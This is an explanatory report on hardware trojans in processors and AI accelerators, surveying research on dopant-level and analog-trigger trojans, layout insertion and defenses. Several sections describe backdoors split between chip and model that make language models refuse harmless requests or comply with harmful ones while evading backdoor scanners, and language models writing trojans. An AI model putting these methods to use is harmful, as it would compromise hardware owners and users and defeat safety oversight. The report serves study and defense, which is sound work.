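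The other version added 1,341 gates and doesn't need a program on the machine beforehand. The attacker sends the computer an unrequested network packet. Before discarding the packet, the operating system reads it to check for errors, which brings its contents into the processor. The added circuitry recognizes the contents as instructions and keeps them in a reserved part of the processor's fast memory, where other software cannot see them. When someone logs in with the attacker's password, the hidden instructions make the login program accept it for any account, and then they erase themselves.

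King and colleagues found that other programs ran 1.34% slower when an attacker used the backdoor to log in and steal the system's password file, and 1.32% slower when the attacker logged in with the real password and stole the same file. Nearly all of the slowdown therefore came from the theft, not the trojan. Leaving the backdoor active all the time slowed other programs by 13%, which an attentive owner might notice.

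The researchers also confirmed that the additions did not lower the processor's clock speed, but they did not run any trojan detection methods against it. They argued that ordinary testing would probably miss the trojan because even a processor with modest memory has at least 2^655,872 possible states, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. The trojan is easier to detect in the source code. The larger trojan added 117 lines to a program of about 11,000, and a colleague who compared the new version with the old one would see all of them.

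### A trojan with no added parts

A foundry does not receive source code, so an attacker there has to work on the finished layout. In 2009, Lin and colleagues proposed a trojan of about 100 gates that leaks an encryption key through the chip's power consumption. They suggested that a foundry could insert it, but they demonstrated it only on an FPGA. When Becker (2013) gave a talk on a new kind of trojan, there were still hardly any published examples at the layout level.

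In *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) left every wire and transistor in place and changed only the doping. They doubted that a foundry could easily fit extra gates into a finished layout, and anyone who photographed the chip's layers could see such gates. Doping adds small amounts of other elements to the silicon, which determines whether a region conducts with positive or negative charges. Changing the doping in certain parts of a gate makes it give the same output whatever its inputs are.

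Their main target was a random number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use such numbers as encryption keys, so an attacker who can predict the numbers can read the messages. The generator produces each 128-bit number by encrypting an internal value, c, with an internal key, K:

r = AES_K(c)

AES, a standard encryption method, encrypts the value c with the 128-bit key K. Normally c and K are both secret, and an attacker has to search 2^128 possibilities. The trojan fixes all of K, and all but n bits of c, at values the attacker knows, so only 2^n outputs are possible. With n = 32 that is about 4.3 billion, which an ordinary computer can try in minutes.

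Each bit is stored in a circuit of 32 transistors, and the attacker can fix a bit at a constant value by altering four of them. For n = 32, the attacker has to fix 224 bits, which means altering only 896 transistors in the whole processor.

Although the trojan is always on, it is hard to catch by testing the output, because AES scrambles its input so thoroughly that the output looks random even when most of the input never changes. With n = 32, the output passed all of NIST's statistical tests. Intel's design also tests itself whenever it powers up, by running a known input through the generator and comparing a 32-bit checksum of the result with a stored value. An attacker can choose the fixed bits so that the checksum still matches, which takes about two billion simulated tries on average. Becker and colleagues could work this out because Intel had published how the self-test works. Their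 evidence comes from layouts and simulation, and they did not build a chip.

They also altered two gates in an encryption circuit that was designed not to reveal its key through its power consumption. The gates still gave correct outputs but drew extra power for certain inputs. Someone who knew the pattern could recover the key from simulated power measurements, while common power attacks worked no better than before. Real measurements contain noise that the simulation left out, so using this trojan in practice would be harder.

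Inspectors can detect dopant trojans, although Becker and colleagues believed that doping could not be seen in a large chip. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, made a chip using the same principle, stripped it down to the layer where the wiring meets the transistors, and could tell the different kinds of doping apart under an electron microscope. This method destroys the chip and takes far more work than a normal inspection, because imaging this layer can require up to 16 times as many pictures as imaging a layer of metal wiring.

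### A2 and the analog trigger

Fixing a gate's output is a crude change, and it is hard to build a selective trigger that way. In a talk about their own trojan, Yang, Hicks and colleagues, in *A2*, described the resulting dilemma. A trojan with an elaborate trigger needs a lot of extra logic, so it shows up in photographs or in measurements of power and heat. A small trojan without a trigger is always on, so it shows up in testing. (The random number generator is an exception, because its faulty output looks normal.)

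In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) avoided the dilemma by building the trigger from an analog component, a capacitor, which stores electric charge. A digital trigger would usually be a counter, which needs many gates. Each time a chosen wire in the processor switches between 0 and 1, a little charge moves onto the capacitor, and some of it leaks away between switches. In normal use the wire switches rarely, so the capacitor stays almost empty. If a program makes the wire switch many times in quick succession, the capacitor's voltage passes a threshold and the payload activates.

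The charge arrives through a second, smaller capacitor, which fills from the power supply and then shares its charge with the main one. Each switch raises the main capacitor's voltage V by

ΔV = (V_supply − V) × C_small / (C_small + C_main)

where C stands for the size of each capacitor. The steps shrink as the voltage rises, and leakage stops the rise altogether if the wire switches too slowly. The trigger also resets itself. Once the wire goes quiet, the charge drains away within a few microseconds, and testing the chip afterward would not reveal that anything had happened.

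Yang and colleagues put A2 into the OR1200, another open-source processor, and had chips made with 65-nanometer technology. They connected the trigger to a wire that signals division by zero, which ordinary programs seldom attempt and almost never repeat. A program that repeatedly divides by zero fills the capacitor, and the payload then changes the bit that records whether the current program has full privileges. They also built a version with two triggers, each connected to its own wire. A program has to alternate between two kinds of division to set it off.

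Both versions worked on all ten chips tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. In separate tests, the trigger fired after an average of about seven to fourteen switches, depending on the design and the switching speed. Five ordinary benchmark programs never set the trojan off at any of the same six temperatures.

The A2 trigger takes up about as much space as one or two ordinary logic cells on a chip of roughly 100,000 gates. A purely digital trojan that Yang and colleagues designed to do the same job needed 91 cells. In their simulations, the trigger delays the wire it taps by about one picosecond, on a chip with a clock period of about 4,000 picoseconds, and uses at most half a microwatt. The processor used between 6 and 24 milliwatts depending on what it was running, so the trojan's power use is too small to distinguish from normal variation. Yang and colleagues measured the processor's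 power, but they did not test most published defenses against A2 and instead explained why those defenses should fail to detect it.

A2 adds a cell and some wires, which a good photograph of the chip would show, whereas a dopant trojan leaves the wiring untouched. But an inspector would have to recognize one extra cell among 100,000 that look much like it. A2 is harder to catch in testing, because it does nothing unless someone runs the right program. Foundry customers test every chip but take apart only a few, so it makes sense for an attacker to accept a change that is visible under inspection in exchange for one that is harder to detect in tests.

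The work attracted attention well beyond the field. Milos Prvulovic, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Communications of the ACM that most people, including most security researchers, had never questioned the integrity of hardware.

### Working from the layout alone

Yang and colleagues produced the layout themselves, so unlike an attacker at a foundry, they already knew which wire carried the division signal and which circuit stored the privilege bit. They argued that such an attacker could use standard tools to recover the circuit from the layout, then simulate it to find the right places. They located the privilege bit in a version of the design without meaningful names, but did not carry out the whole attack from a layout alone.

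*Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2021) describes an attack by a single foundry employee who has the finished layout, the foundry's library of standard parts and commercial design software. Such software can add a few gates to a finished layout without moving anything else. Engineers use this feature to fix bugs shortly before production, and an attacker can use it just as well to insert a trojan.

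Their test chip, also made at 65 nanometers, had four encryption circuits, each with a trojan. When a circuit finishes encrypting and goes idle, its trojan leaks the secret key two bits at a time by drawing one of four levels of power. Someone measuring the chip's power supply can read the key directly. All 25 packaged chips functioned correctly, and the attack succeeded on every sample that Perez and Pagliarini tested.

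They recovered the circuit from the layout in 17 minutes, estimated its speed and power in 48, and inserted all four trojans in 6, for a total of 1 hour and 11 minutes. Producing a new layout with the trojans included would have taken more than six hours and moved the original parts.

The total leaves out the time an attacker needs to find the security-critical parts of the layout, which Perez and Pagliarini considered too dependent on skill to estimate. On a chip with four known encryption circuits, this may be quick, since AES has a regular structure that an expert can recognize. On a data-center GPU, finding those parts could be most of the work. Inserting the trojan should take no longer on a large chip, but estimating timing and power would. An attacker in a hurry might have to accept rougher estimates and a more noticeable trojan.

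These results answer part of Becker and colleagues' doubt about added gates. Space and wiring were not a serious obstacle, even in the crowded layouts that Perez and Pagliarini deliberately chose. But an inspector could still see the added gates.

### How much room a layout leaves

Because wires need space, designers typically fill only 60–70% of a layout with working parts and put inactive filler in the gaps. An attacker can remove the filler without affecting how the chip works.

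*An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries*, co-written by Hicks from the A2 team, measured how useful these gaps are. The researchers wrote a tool, ICAS, that looks for places where a trojan could go. Each place needs a large enough gap, an exposed stretch of security-critical wire, and a route between them short enough for signals to arrive on time. They ran the tool on more than 60 layouts of a processor, an AES encryption circuit and a signal-processing circuit, all designed for 45-nanometer production.

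The space a trojan needs varies by a factor of more than 100. The table gives the requirements of the four trojans studied, measured in the small slots that make up a chip's layout.

| Trojan | Logic cells | Slots needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| A2 with its analog trigger | 2 | 20 |
| Digital trojan that raises a program's privileges | 25 | 342 |
| Digital imitation of A2 | 91 | 1,444 |
| Trojan that leaks an encryption key | 187 | 2,553 |

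The simplest defense is to pack the chip more tightly. Raising the density to 90% removed many of the large gaps but not all, and at that density the designer may not have enough room to make the chip run at its intended speed. A more targeted defense fills the gaps near security-critical wires with working circuits, so that testing would reveal if an attacker removed them. This left fewer places to insert a trojan, but gaps farther away were still usable. Existing defenses left from tens to thousands of ways to insert an attack, depending on the chip and the trojan.

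These counts are useful for comparing two versions of the same chip, or for showing that a defense has closed every opening for a particular trojan. They are not probabilities. A layout with 1,000 openings isn't necessarily ten times as easy to attack as one with 100, because an attacker needs only one. The tool also considers only added circuitry, and filling every gap would not stop a dopant trojan, which needs no extra space.

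Research on defenses has continued. *TroLLoc* (2024), for example, combines a hardened layout with logic locking, which makes a circuit work properly only after its owner loads a secret key. A foundry without the key will find it harder to work out what the circuit does and where to attack it.

### Trojans written by language models

All of these trojans took experts to design. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether a language model can supply some of that expertise. In one experiment, GHOST, researchers asked GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 to add trojans to the source code of three small circuits: a memory, an encryption circuit and a serial port. GPT-4 did best and produced working trojans in most attempts. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger, so the results probably understate what a model could do now.

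Like King and colleagues, someone using such a model edits source code, so the model reduces the skill an attacker needs but not the access. It would most help a thief who has broken into a chip company but doesn't understand chip design, although the altered code would still have to get past the company's reviewers. The benefit to an attacker at a foundry is less clear, because a layout contains no readable code. Success on three small circuits is also little evidence that the model would work on a design with billions of transistors.

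Most published work uses language models for defense. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) surveys this research and applies it to the NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator, a small accelerator whose design NVIDIA has made public. The researchers gave an automated workflow the module that passes configuration requests to the rest of the accelerator. The workflow listed the module's sensitive signals, flagged that the module never checks whether a request's sender has permission, and wrote tests to confirm this. In simulation, 30 of 31 test requests reached the accelerator's internal units unchecked, and the other went to an unused address. Hasan and colleagues do not conclude that chips using the design are vulnerable, because other parts of a chip may block such requests first.

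An attacker with stolen source code could use the same ability to find the security-critical parts of a design. Perez and Pagliarini could not say how long this step would take. Defenders do have an advantage, because they can check a model's suggestions openly, with as many simulations as they like.

### What the experiments leave open

None of these experiments took place inside a leading-edge foundry, and no one had to deceive a foundry's staff. Yang and colleagues, like Perez and Pagliarini, designed both the victim's chip and the trojan, then had the result manufactured. They did not need to alter another company's files, explain an unexpected change to a colleague or keep a secret for years. The 1 hour and 11 minutes is therefore the computer time for one part of an attack. The cost of recruiting an insider and the chance of getting caught remain unknown, and a laboratory experiment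 cannot easily measure either.

The fabricated chips were also much simpler than an AI accelerator and used much older technology. These differences may not make the real attack harder. Yang and colleagues point out that 65-nanometer technology was poorly suited to A2, because its transistors leak more charge than either older ones or newer ones made with better insulating materials. They expected a complex modern processor to offer more suitable wires, though it also has several copies of many circuits, and a program might not use the copy the attacker had tapped. These predictions are reasonable, but no one has publicly tested them at the scale of a modern accelerator.

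Skeptics also object that software attacks are cheaper. A press report on King's work, reproduced in the University of Illinois Siebel School's *Research Team Develops Malicious Hardware*, accepted that the trojan would be almost undetectable but said that using it in the real world would take a lot of work. King and colleagues largely agree about the cost. They expect amateur hackers to have no interest, but think that governments and organized criminals would pay if the target were valuable enough.

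The objection is stronger for some trojans than others. A2 and the smaller of King's two trojans are useful only to an attacker who can already run a program on the target machine, and that attacker could often gain full control through an ordinary software flaw instead. The network backdoor and the weakened random number generator don't have this limitation, so they are better examples of trojans that would be worth the expense.

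The usual reply is that a chip cannot be patched, so a trojan lasts as long as the hardware, while a software flaw may be fixed the day after someone discovers it. Yang and colleagues add in their talk that better software security pushes attackers toward lower layers, so the price advantage of software attacks may shrink.

Owners can sometimes work around a trojan, however. An operating system can mix the processor's random numbers with numbers from another source, which would protect its keys from Becker and colleagues' trojan even if nobody knew the trojan was there. A cloud company that learned of A2 could try to block programs that divide by zero thousands of times in a row. Different trojans need different workarounds, and for some the owner would have to replace the chips.

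A hardware trojan's permanence is also a problem for the attacker, who has to guess months or years ahead who will buy the chip and what software it will run, and cannot correct a mistake after production. King and colleagues' design reduces this problem more than the others do because the attacker can send new instructions over the network after the chip is in use. But the owner's network monitoring could record each packet the attacker sends.

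## Experiments with trojans in AI accelerators

Trojans in general-purpose processors mostly give an attacker control of a machine or a copy of its keys. In an AI accelerator, a trojan can also change a model's answers while the rest of the computer works normally. Researchers have demonstrated this with image classifiers and, in November 2026, with language models, but none used a data-center chip.

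### What makes accelerators different

A neural network spends most of its time multiplying inputs by weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and adding up the results. Accelerators therefore contain many copies of the same multiply-and-add unit, so an attacker who alters the unit's design alters every copy. Heidary and Joardar (2026), in *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition*, describe the systolic array, a layout that Google's TPUs use. The units form a square grid, with one set of numbers entering along the rows and another along the columns. Each unit multiplies the pair of numbers that reaches it and adds the product to a running total.

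An attacker can also target the model's weights. A large model doesn't fit in the chip's own memory, so the accelerator loads it piece by piece. A trojan at the point where the data enters can read or change any weight that passes through.

Wrong answers are also harder to notice in AI accelerators than in most other chips. If an encryption circuit gets one bit wrong, the message becomes unreadable, but a neural network usually gives the same answer after a small error. Small errors are normal because accelerators round their numbers. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding 1 to 2,048 twice gives 2,048, but adding the two 1s first gives 2,050. Two chips without trojans can therefore disagree if they add numbers in different orders, and an owner can't treat every mismatch as tampering.

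Hasan and colleagues also list stealing valuable weights as a reason to attack an accelerator, but the experiments described here all involve changing a model's output.

### How much a few numbers matter

Suppose a small model has to tell stop signs from right-of-way signs. For a certain picture of a stop sign, its last layer receives two signals with the values 2 and 1, and computes a score for each answer:

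stop = 0.75 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2

right of way = 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1

The higher score wins, so the answer is "stop".

A 16-bit floating-point number has a sign bit, five exponent bits that set its rough size, and ten mantissa bits that set its exact value. For a weight smaller than 1, changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. This would turn the weight of 0.25 into 16,384 and raise the score for "right of way" to about 32,768, so the model would give that answer for almost any picture. Changing the lowest mantissa bit would only turn 0.25 into about 0.2502, and the answer would still be "stop".

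An attacker who wants to stay hidden can change the scores only for pictures in which the sign has a certain sticker on it. For example, the last layer might also receive a third signal, which is 0 for normal pictures and 4 when the sticker is present, and both answers might give this signal a weight of 0. The attacker raises the weight for "right of way" to 0.5. Normal pictures get the same scores as before, but with the sticker the score for "right of way" becomes 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, which is higher than the other answer's 2.

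In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed on a real GPU how much damage a single flipped bit can do. They used Rowhammer rather than a trojan. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows of memory so often that electric charge leaks from neighboring rows and bits there flip. On an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU also available in the cloud, they found eight bits they could flip in the four memory banks they tested.

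Lin and colleagues then arranged for the weights of five image classifiers to be stored in those bits. When a flip hit the highest exponent bit of one weight, average accuracy fell from 71% to less than 0.1%. They made 50 attempts on each model, which took about half an hour, but eight were usually enough. Flips in the mantissa lowered average accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points.

The attack works only if the attacker's program shares the GPU with the victim's and error-correcting code (ECC), which repairs single flipped bits, is off. It flipped no bits on an A100, a data-center GPU with high-bandwidth memory. According to *GPUThor* (2026), other researchers later used Rowhammer on GPUs to take control of the whole machine, but they flipped so few bits that ECC was still sufficient protection. *GPUThor* itself describes an attack on GPUs with ECC on.

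A trojan between the memory and the multipliers could avoid these obstacles, because it could change a weight after the ECC had checked it and would not need thousands of memory accesses. But a model whose accuracy has dropped to 0.1% is obviously broken, so this kind of damage is mainly useful for sabotage.

### Replacing weights inside the chip

In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) built a trojan that works like the sticker example. This was difficult because an attacker who alters a chip doesn't yet know which models it will run or which weights to change.

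The researchers designed a trojan that the attacker can program later. The attacker adds a circuit that can recognize and replace weights, but leaves its list of replacements empty. Once the chip is in a product, such as a car, the attacker copies the model from the device, works out which weights to change, and loads the new values into the trojan. This could happen in a workshop or through a software update. From then on, the trojan compares incoming weights with its list and replaces the ones that match. If the chip runs a different model, the trojan does nothing.

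The trojan has very little memory, so the backdoor must change as few weights as possible. Warnecke and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the model and looked for the changes that minimize

error on normal pictures + error on pictures with the attacker's pattern + λ × Σ|δ_i|

where δ_i is the change to weight i, and λ sets how heavily to penalize changes. They then kept only the largest changes, as many as the backdoor needed to work on 90% of the pictures with the pattern. A pattern covering 1% of the picture required 617 changed weights, but one covering 6.25% required only seven. Accuracy on normal pictures fell by at most 0.21 percentage points.

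Penalizing the number of weight changes instead of their size reduced the number to two. But accelerators usually convert weights to a less precise format, using a scale that depends on the largest and smallest weights. The two changes were so large that they stretched the scale, and nearly all of the layer's roughly 44,000 weights came out different after conversion. The trojan would have had to store all of them.

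For the hardware test, Warnecke and colleagues added the trojan to a commercial accelerator design from the chip company Xilinx and ran it on an FPGA. The design's source code is public but encrypted, and the encryption standard has known weaknesses, so an outsider could alter it. The trojan replaced 30 weights and made the accelerator classify stop signs with the pattern as right-of-way signs. It added 0.24% to the accelerator's circuitry and did not slow it down. Warnecke and colleagues describe the 30 weights as 0.069% of the model's parameters, but this seems to count only the last layer, so the share of the whole network would be much smaller.

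Updating the model would disable the trojan, because the incoming weights would no longer match its list. But the replacement weights still worked well after 20 rounds of further training, so the researchers suggest that the trojan could compare only the highest bits of each weight.

The attacker needs access twice, once to the chip's design or production and once to the finished product. Someone who can reprogram a car's accelerator could probably tamper with the stored model during the same visit, which would be far easier than making a trojan. But the trojan leaves the stored model unchanged, so the model's checksum or digital signature remains valid. Warnecke and colleagues accept that the attack takes considerable resources and expect it to appeal mainly to governments and multinational companies. Such an attacker could put the trojan in every car and load the backdoor into only a few.

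### Splitting a backdoor between model and chip

A trojan that stores replacement weights needs memory for them. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) makes the circuit smaller by moving part of the attack into the model. The attack changes both the hardware and the model, and neither change is harmful alone.

The attacker edits the model so that a neuron, one of its many intermediate results, has a high value when a picture contains a certain small square and a low value otherwise. The edit barely changes the model's answers. On the altered chip, one circuit checks the neuron's sign bit. If the value is positive, a second circuit raises the score of the attacker's chosen answer above all the others. A more conservative version uses three neurons in different layers and activates only when all three are unusually high.

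Amgain and colleagues tested the attack with three types of image classifier on four standard image datasets. On normal hardware, the edited models gave the attacker's answer for at most 0.6% of images containing the square. With the trojan, the one-neuron version succeeded every time, and the three-neuron version succeeded 93% to 100% of the time. Accuracy on normal images fell by up to 2.8 percentage points. The largest drops were on ImageNet, the most difficult of the four datasets, where the unedited models were right only about 70% of the time.

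The trojan's size does not depend on the model. In 45-nanometer technology, it would take up 71 to 100 square micrometers, or at most 0.1% of the area of any accelerator in the study. It would increase power use by 3.4% in the smallest accelerator and by no more than 0.05% in the others. These figures are estimates from chip design software, not measurements of a manufactured chip.

The attacker in this case is a company that a customer hires to put a model onto a specialized chip. The customer may have downloaded a model that someone had already edited. If the customer trained the model, the company can edit it before installing it. The customer could then discover the edit by comparing the installed weights with the originals, but a finished device often provides no practical way to read the installed weights.

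### Language models

A language model is harder to attack this way because the trigger can appear anywhere in a text, and the attacker usually wants a sensible reply, not just a higher score for one answer. In *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?*, Amgain, Paria and colleagues (2026) found a way around both problems.

They first tried the old method of giving one neuron an unusually high value. When they made the value only slightly higher than normal, the trojan missed about a fifth of the triggers. When they made it much higher, the trojan caught 98% of them, but a program that inspects edited models flagged 87.5% of the inputs that contained the trigger.

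The researchers therefore switched to comparing neurons with each other, so that no single value has to be unusual. The trojan checks up to eight pairs of values and activates if, in every pair, the value the attacker expects to be higher is higher. With normal text, each comparison matches the attacker's expectation about half the time. If the eight comparisons were independent, all would match by chance at one position in 2^8 = 256, which is too often for a text of several hundred words. To reduce false activations, the researchers chose pairs that rule out different kinds of normal text and edited the model to make the differences larger. In tests on three models, the check caught 98% to 100% of the prompts with a trigger and was wrongly set off by 0.7% to 1.7% of the others.

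When the trojan activates, it overwrites a handful of the thousands of values in each of a few later layers. The new values are slightly higher than any that normal text produced in the researchers' samples. The attacker has also edited the model so that these values together act as a key that triggers the malicious reply, and ideally nothing else does. The trojan supplies the key once, and the model then generates the whole reply without further interference from the hardware.

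This division of work saves a lot of circuitry. When the researchers changed an unedited model's internal values directly to make it refuse requests, it refused 82% of the time with 2,048 stored numbers, but only 27% of the time with 100. The edited model refused 100% of the time with 20 stored numbers.

The table shows how often prompts with a trigger produced the reply the attacker wanted. The last part of each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

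| Model | Attacker's aim | Without trojan | With trojan |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Refuse harmless requests | 3.3% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Comply with harmful requests | 3.1% | 82.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | Refuse harmless requests | 9.4% | 99.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | Comply with harmful requests | 0.0% | 82.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | Refuse harmless requests | 1.3% | 91.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | Comply with harmful requests | 10.1% | 78.2% |

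The two smaller models' scores on a general knowledge test changed by less than one percentage point. However, the trojan raised Qwen's refusal rate on harmless requests without a trigger from 1.7% to 5.1%.

The trigger can also be a word that the model writes. For example, a request to recommend an AI assistant might lead the model to write "OpenAI", which can activate the trojan. The trojan can distinguish the model's words from the user's because the accelerator processes them in separate phases. Screening prompts for suspicious words would not stop this version, which succeeded more than 99% of the time on both Qwen and Llama-2-7B. But it raised Qwen's refusal rate for ordinary requests from about 10% to 17%, which a company with many users might well notice.

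Amgain and colleagues built the trojan's circuitry into an FPGA design for a tiny language model with 260,000 parameters. The original design used 232,998 lookup tables, the small blocks of logic that make up an FPGA. The altered design used four more, along with six more one-bit storage elements. The trojan itself almost certainly uses more than four lookup tables, because comparing two 32-bit numbers involves 64 bits, and four tables with six inputs each can read only 24. The design software must have saved some logic elsewhere, and the researchers note that its results vary slightly from run to run. The trojan seems too small to stand out from this variation.

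The success rates and hardware overhead come from different setups. The FPGA design is much too small for a model with billions of parameters, and the researchers say their hardware simulations show that the circuit overwrites the right values, not that the attack changes a model's replies.

### What separate inspections miss

A program that scans a model for backdoors typically looks for an input that causes a strange output, or for traces of the connection between them. A model with a split backdoor contains no such connection, so on normal hardware it gives the right answer even when the input contains the trigger.

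Two well-known scanners failed to detect HAMLOCK, but they also missed a conventional backdoor that the researchers tried for comparison, so their failure is weak evidence that splitting a backdoor hides it. Two methods that look for suspicious inputs provide better evidence. They caught between 81% and 100% of the inputs that activate the conventional backdoor, but did no better than guessing with HAMLOCK. In the language model study, the program that had flagged the unusually high neuron caught every trigger for a conventional backdoor. It caught at most 13.5% of the triggers for the split one, and flagged normal inputs at about the same rate.

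An inspector who examines only the chip would struggle to recognize the trojan, which consists mainly of a few comparisons between numbers. Such comparisons are common in an accelerator, and the chip's design does not reveal what the numbers represent. Only someone with the edited model could tell that one of them responds to a small square or a particular word. Random tests are unlikely to expose the trojan. In simulation, Amgain and colleagues fed the altered language model hardware up to 100,000 random inputs without activating the payload. The claim that inspectors could not find the HAMLOCK trojan is less well supported, because its designers argued that hardware tests would miss it but did not run any.

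Testing the model and the chip together gives a defender a better chance, because the complete backdoor is then present, but detection is still difficult. Two methods that examine only a system's inputs and outputs did little or no better than guessing against HAMLOCK, even with the trojan active. BEAT, which examines the first words of a reply, did much better on language models that the attacker had set up to comply with harmful requests. At a setting that wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs, it caught 93% to 97% of the attacks. When the researchers delayed the payload so that each reply began with 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary refusal, BEAT's detection rate dropped to between 5% and 12%, and examining more of the reply did not help.

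A more direct test is to run the same model on the suspect chip and on hardware from an unrelated supplier, and compare the outputs. The defender needs the exact weights on the device, including any changes the supplier made when installing them. The comparison has to allow for rounding and for the partly random word selection in language models. The hardest part is including the trigger in the test inputs, because the defender doesn't know what it is.

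An operator can recheck real requests instead of guessing, for example by rerunning a random 1% of its traffic on other hardware. The chance of rechecking at least one of n attacks is then 1 − 0.99^n, which is 1% for a single attack and 63% for a hundred. This would probably catch an attacker who uses the backdoor routinely but miss one who uses it once, on an important target.

HAMLOCK favors catching the problem before production. It suggests that chip design software could check the path a model's data will take through the chip against the chip's layout, and flag anything that doesn't belong. It reports no known product that does this. The check would also be difficult if the suspected supplier runs the software.

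### Chips that wear out early

An attacker who only wants an accelerator to fail does not need a trigger or any knowledge of the model. Heidary and Joardar propose an attack that swaps some of the wires in the multipliers and adds no circuitry.

A multiplier consists largely of full adders, small circuits that each add three bits. The order of the bits doesn't affect the sum, so swapping two input wires leaves every result correct. But each input leads to different transistors, and PMOS transistors, about half of those on a chip, age and become slower while their input is 0. An attacker can find out which wires are most often 0 and connect them so that the same few transistors on the slowest path are aging most of the time.

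Chipmakers expect some aging and allow extra time in each clock cycle. The altered multipliers work normally until aging uses up this margin, and then some results arrive too late and are wrong. In simulations of 8-bit multipliers, swapping wires along the slowest path added 29% or 48% to the delay, on top of normal aging, after four years, depending on the type of multiplier. Swapping wires throughout one of these multipliers meant that 16% of all possible multiplications could go wrong after four years.

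After four years, accuracy had fallen by an average of 51% for image classifiers and 14% for transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. One image classifier's accuracy fell from 82% to 22% with 6-bit multipliers, but only from 86% to 56% with 16-bit ones.

All these results come from simulations based on a 22-nanometer manufacturing process, and no one has made such a chip and aged it. The simulations also assume that the safety margin covers exactly four years of normal aging and that the owner does nothing when errors appear. Running the chip at a lower clock speed would give the slow transistors more time and should fix many of the errors, but would reduce performance. Some owners will also replace their accelerators before the damage shows.

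The attacker has to be a foundry or a supplier of third-party IP, and can't choose the day of the failure or the victim. The attack is therefore useful for harming a chipmaker's reputation or a whole country's computing capacity, but not for targeting one company's model. Sabotage may also be hard to prove, because a chip that fails after three years looks like a poorly made one.

### Would these attacks work in a data center?

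None of the trojans was in a commercial data-center accelerator. Warnecke and colleagues came closest to a real product by putting their trojan in a commercial design on an FPGA board. They argue that their FPGA is a good stand-in for a custom chip because Google's TPU has a similar structure. The comparison is plausible for the part of the chip that loads weights, but a TPU is far larger and runs models with billions of weights spread over many chips. HAMLOCK explicitly excludes commercial GPUs and considers only specialized chips for small devices. The language model attack also targets such devices, although the researchers tested it on a model with 70 billion parameters.

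The assumptions about suppliers are fairly realistic for small devices. A company that makes cameras or medical instruments may well hire a specialist to fit a model to a custom chip, and the specialist then has both the model's weights and the chip's design. For data centers, by contrast, NVIDIA sells the same GPU to thousands of customers, most of whom never show it their weights. Those customers also replace their models much more often than their chips, so a trojan that checks particular neurons in one model would soon be useless.

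Flexible chips such as GPUs pose another difficulty, because almost any unit may compute a given neuron. In a chip made for a single model, a neuron always passes through the same circuit. HAMLOCK argues that the attacker can also control the compiler, the software that assigns calculations to units, and can steer the right neurons to the altered units. But someone who controls the compiler could change the model's answers in software and would hardly need a trojan.

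Smith and Ingram likewise consider ordinary hacking more practical than many published attacks on AI, which often don't reflect the conditions in which real systems operate. Criminals already exploit people's trust in downloaded models, which doesn't require tampering with a chip. In early 2024, more than 100 models on the sharing site Hugging Face turned out to contain malicious code that could run when someone loaded the model.

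The argument is weaker when the attacker can get the weights without help. Companies release many capable models for anyone to download, so an attacker can study these models, or publish an edited copy and hope that people use it. With a programmable trojan like the one in *Evil from Within*, the attacker also doesn't need to know the model in advance. Programming the trojan in a car requires reaching the device, but cloud customers routinely run their own programs on a data center's accelerators, and one of those programs might be able to program the trojan, though no one has publicly tested this.

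## How trojans are searched for and how often they are found

Someone who suspects a trojan in an accelerator can run tests on the chip, examine its design, measure its power use and timing, or open it and photograph the circuits. In published trials, researchers using these methods have often found most of the trojans they looked for. But other researchers, not attackers, wrote nearly all of those trojans, and every method misses some kinds completely.

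### The odds against a random test

Suppose a trojan activates when n signals in a chip have one particular combination of values. If all combinations are equally likely, one random test in 2^n activates it. Activating a 64-bit trigger therefore takes about 1.8 × 10^19 tests on average. At a billion tests a second, roughly one per clock cycle, this would take about 585 years.

Each extra bit in a trojan's trigger doubles the tester's work but requires only one more gate. A trigger that checks 64 signals needs 63 two-input AND gates, or roughly 400 transistors. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPU has 208 billion transistors, so even a trojan of 1,000 transistors would add only about five per billion.

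In a real chip, some signals are 1 half the time and others almost never. Four independent signals that are each 1 in one test out of a thousand will all be 1 together once in 10^12 tests on average, which takes only about 17 minutes at the same speed. An attacker therefore has to choose the signals carefully, and a tester can also make use of knowing which signals are rarely 1.

### Functional testing

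Manufacturers test every chip for defects, but these tests are not designed to find trojans. Software generates the test patterns from the trojan-free design so that a broken wire or transistor will cause a wrong output, and no pattern targets a gate that is not in that design.

A tester looking for trojans starts by simulating the design and listing the signals that rarely change. The tester then searches for inputs that give several of these signals their rare values at once. *AdaTest* automates this search with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error. This can be much faster than random testing. However, attackers can simulate the design too, and they need only one combination that the tester doesn't try.

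*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2024), a paper on evaluating trojan detectors, points out that this kind of testing never produces a false positive. A wrong output means the chip has a flaw, although it may be an innocent design mistake. A chip that passes may still contain a trojan.

Some trojans never produce a wrong output. Perez and Pagliarini's trojan leaks a key through the power supply while the encryption works normally, and Becker and colleagues' weakened random number generator passed standard statistical tests. Simulating the design would not reveal A2 either, because a foundry adds the trojan's capacitor after the design is finished.

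### Examining the design

If a company has a chip's source code, its engineers can look for a trojan by reading the code instead of waiting for the trojan to activate. However, a large chip has far too much code for one person to read closely.

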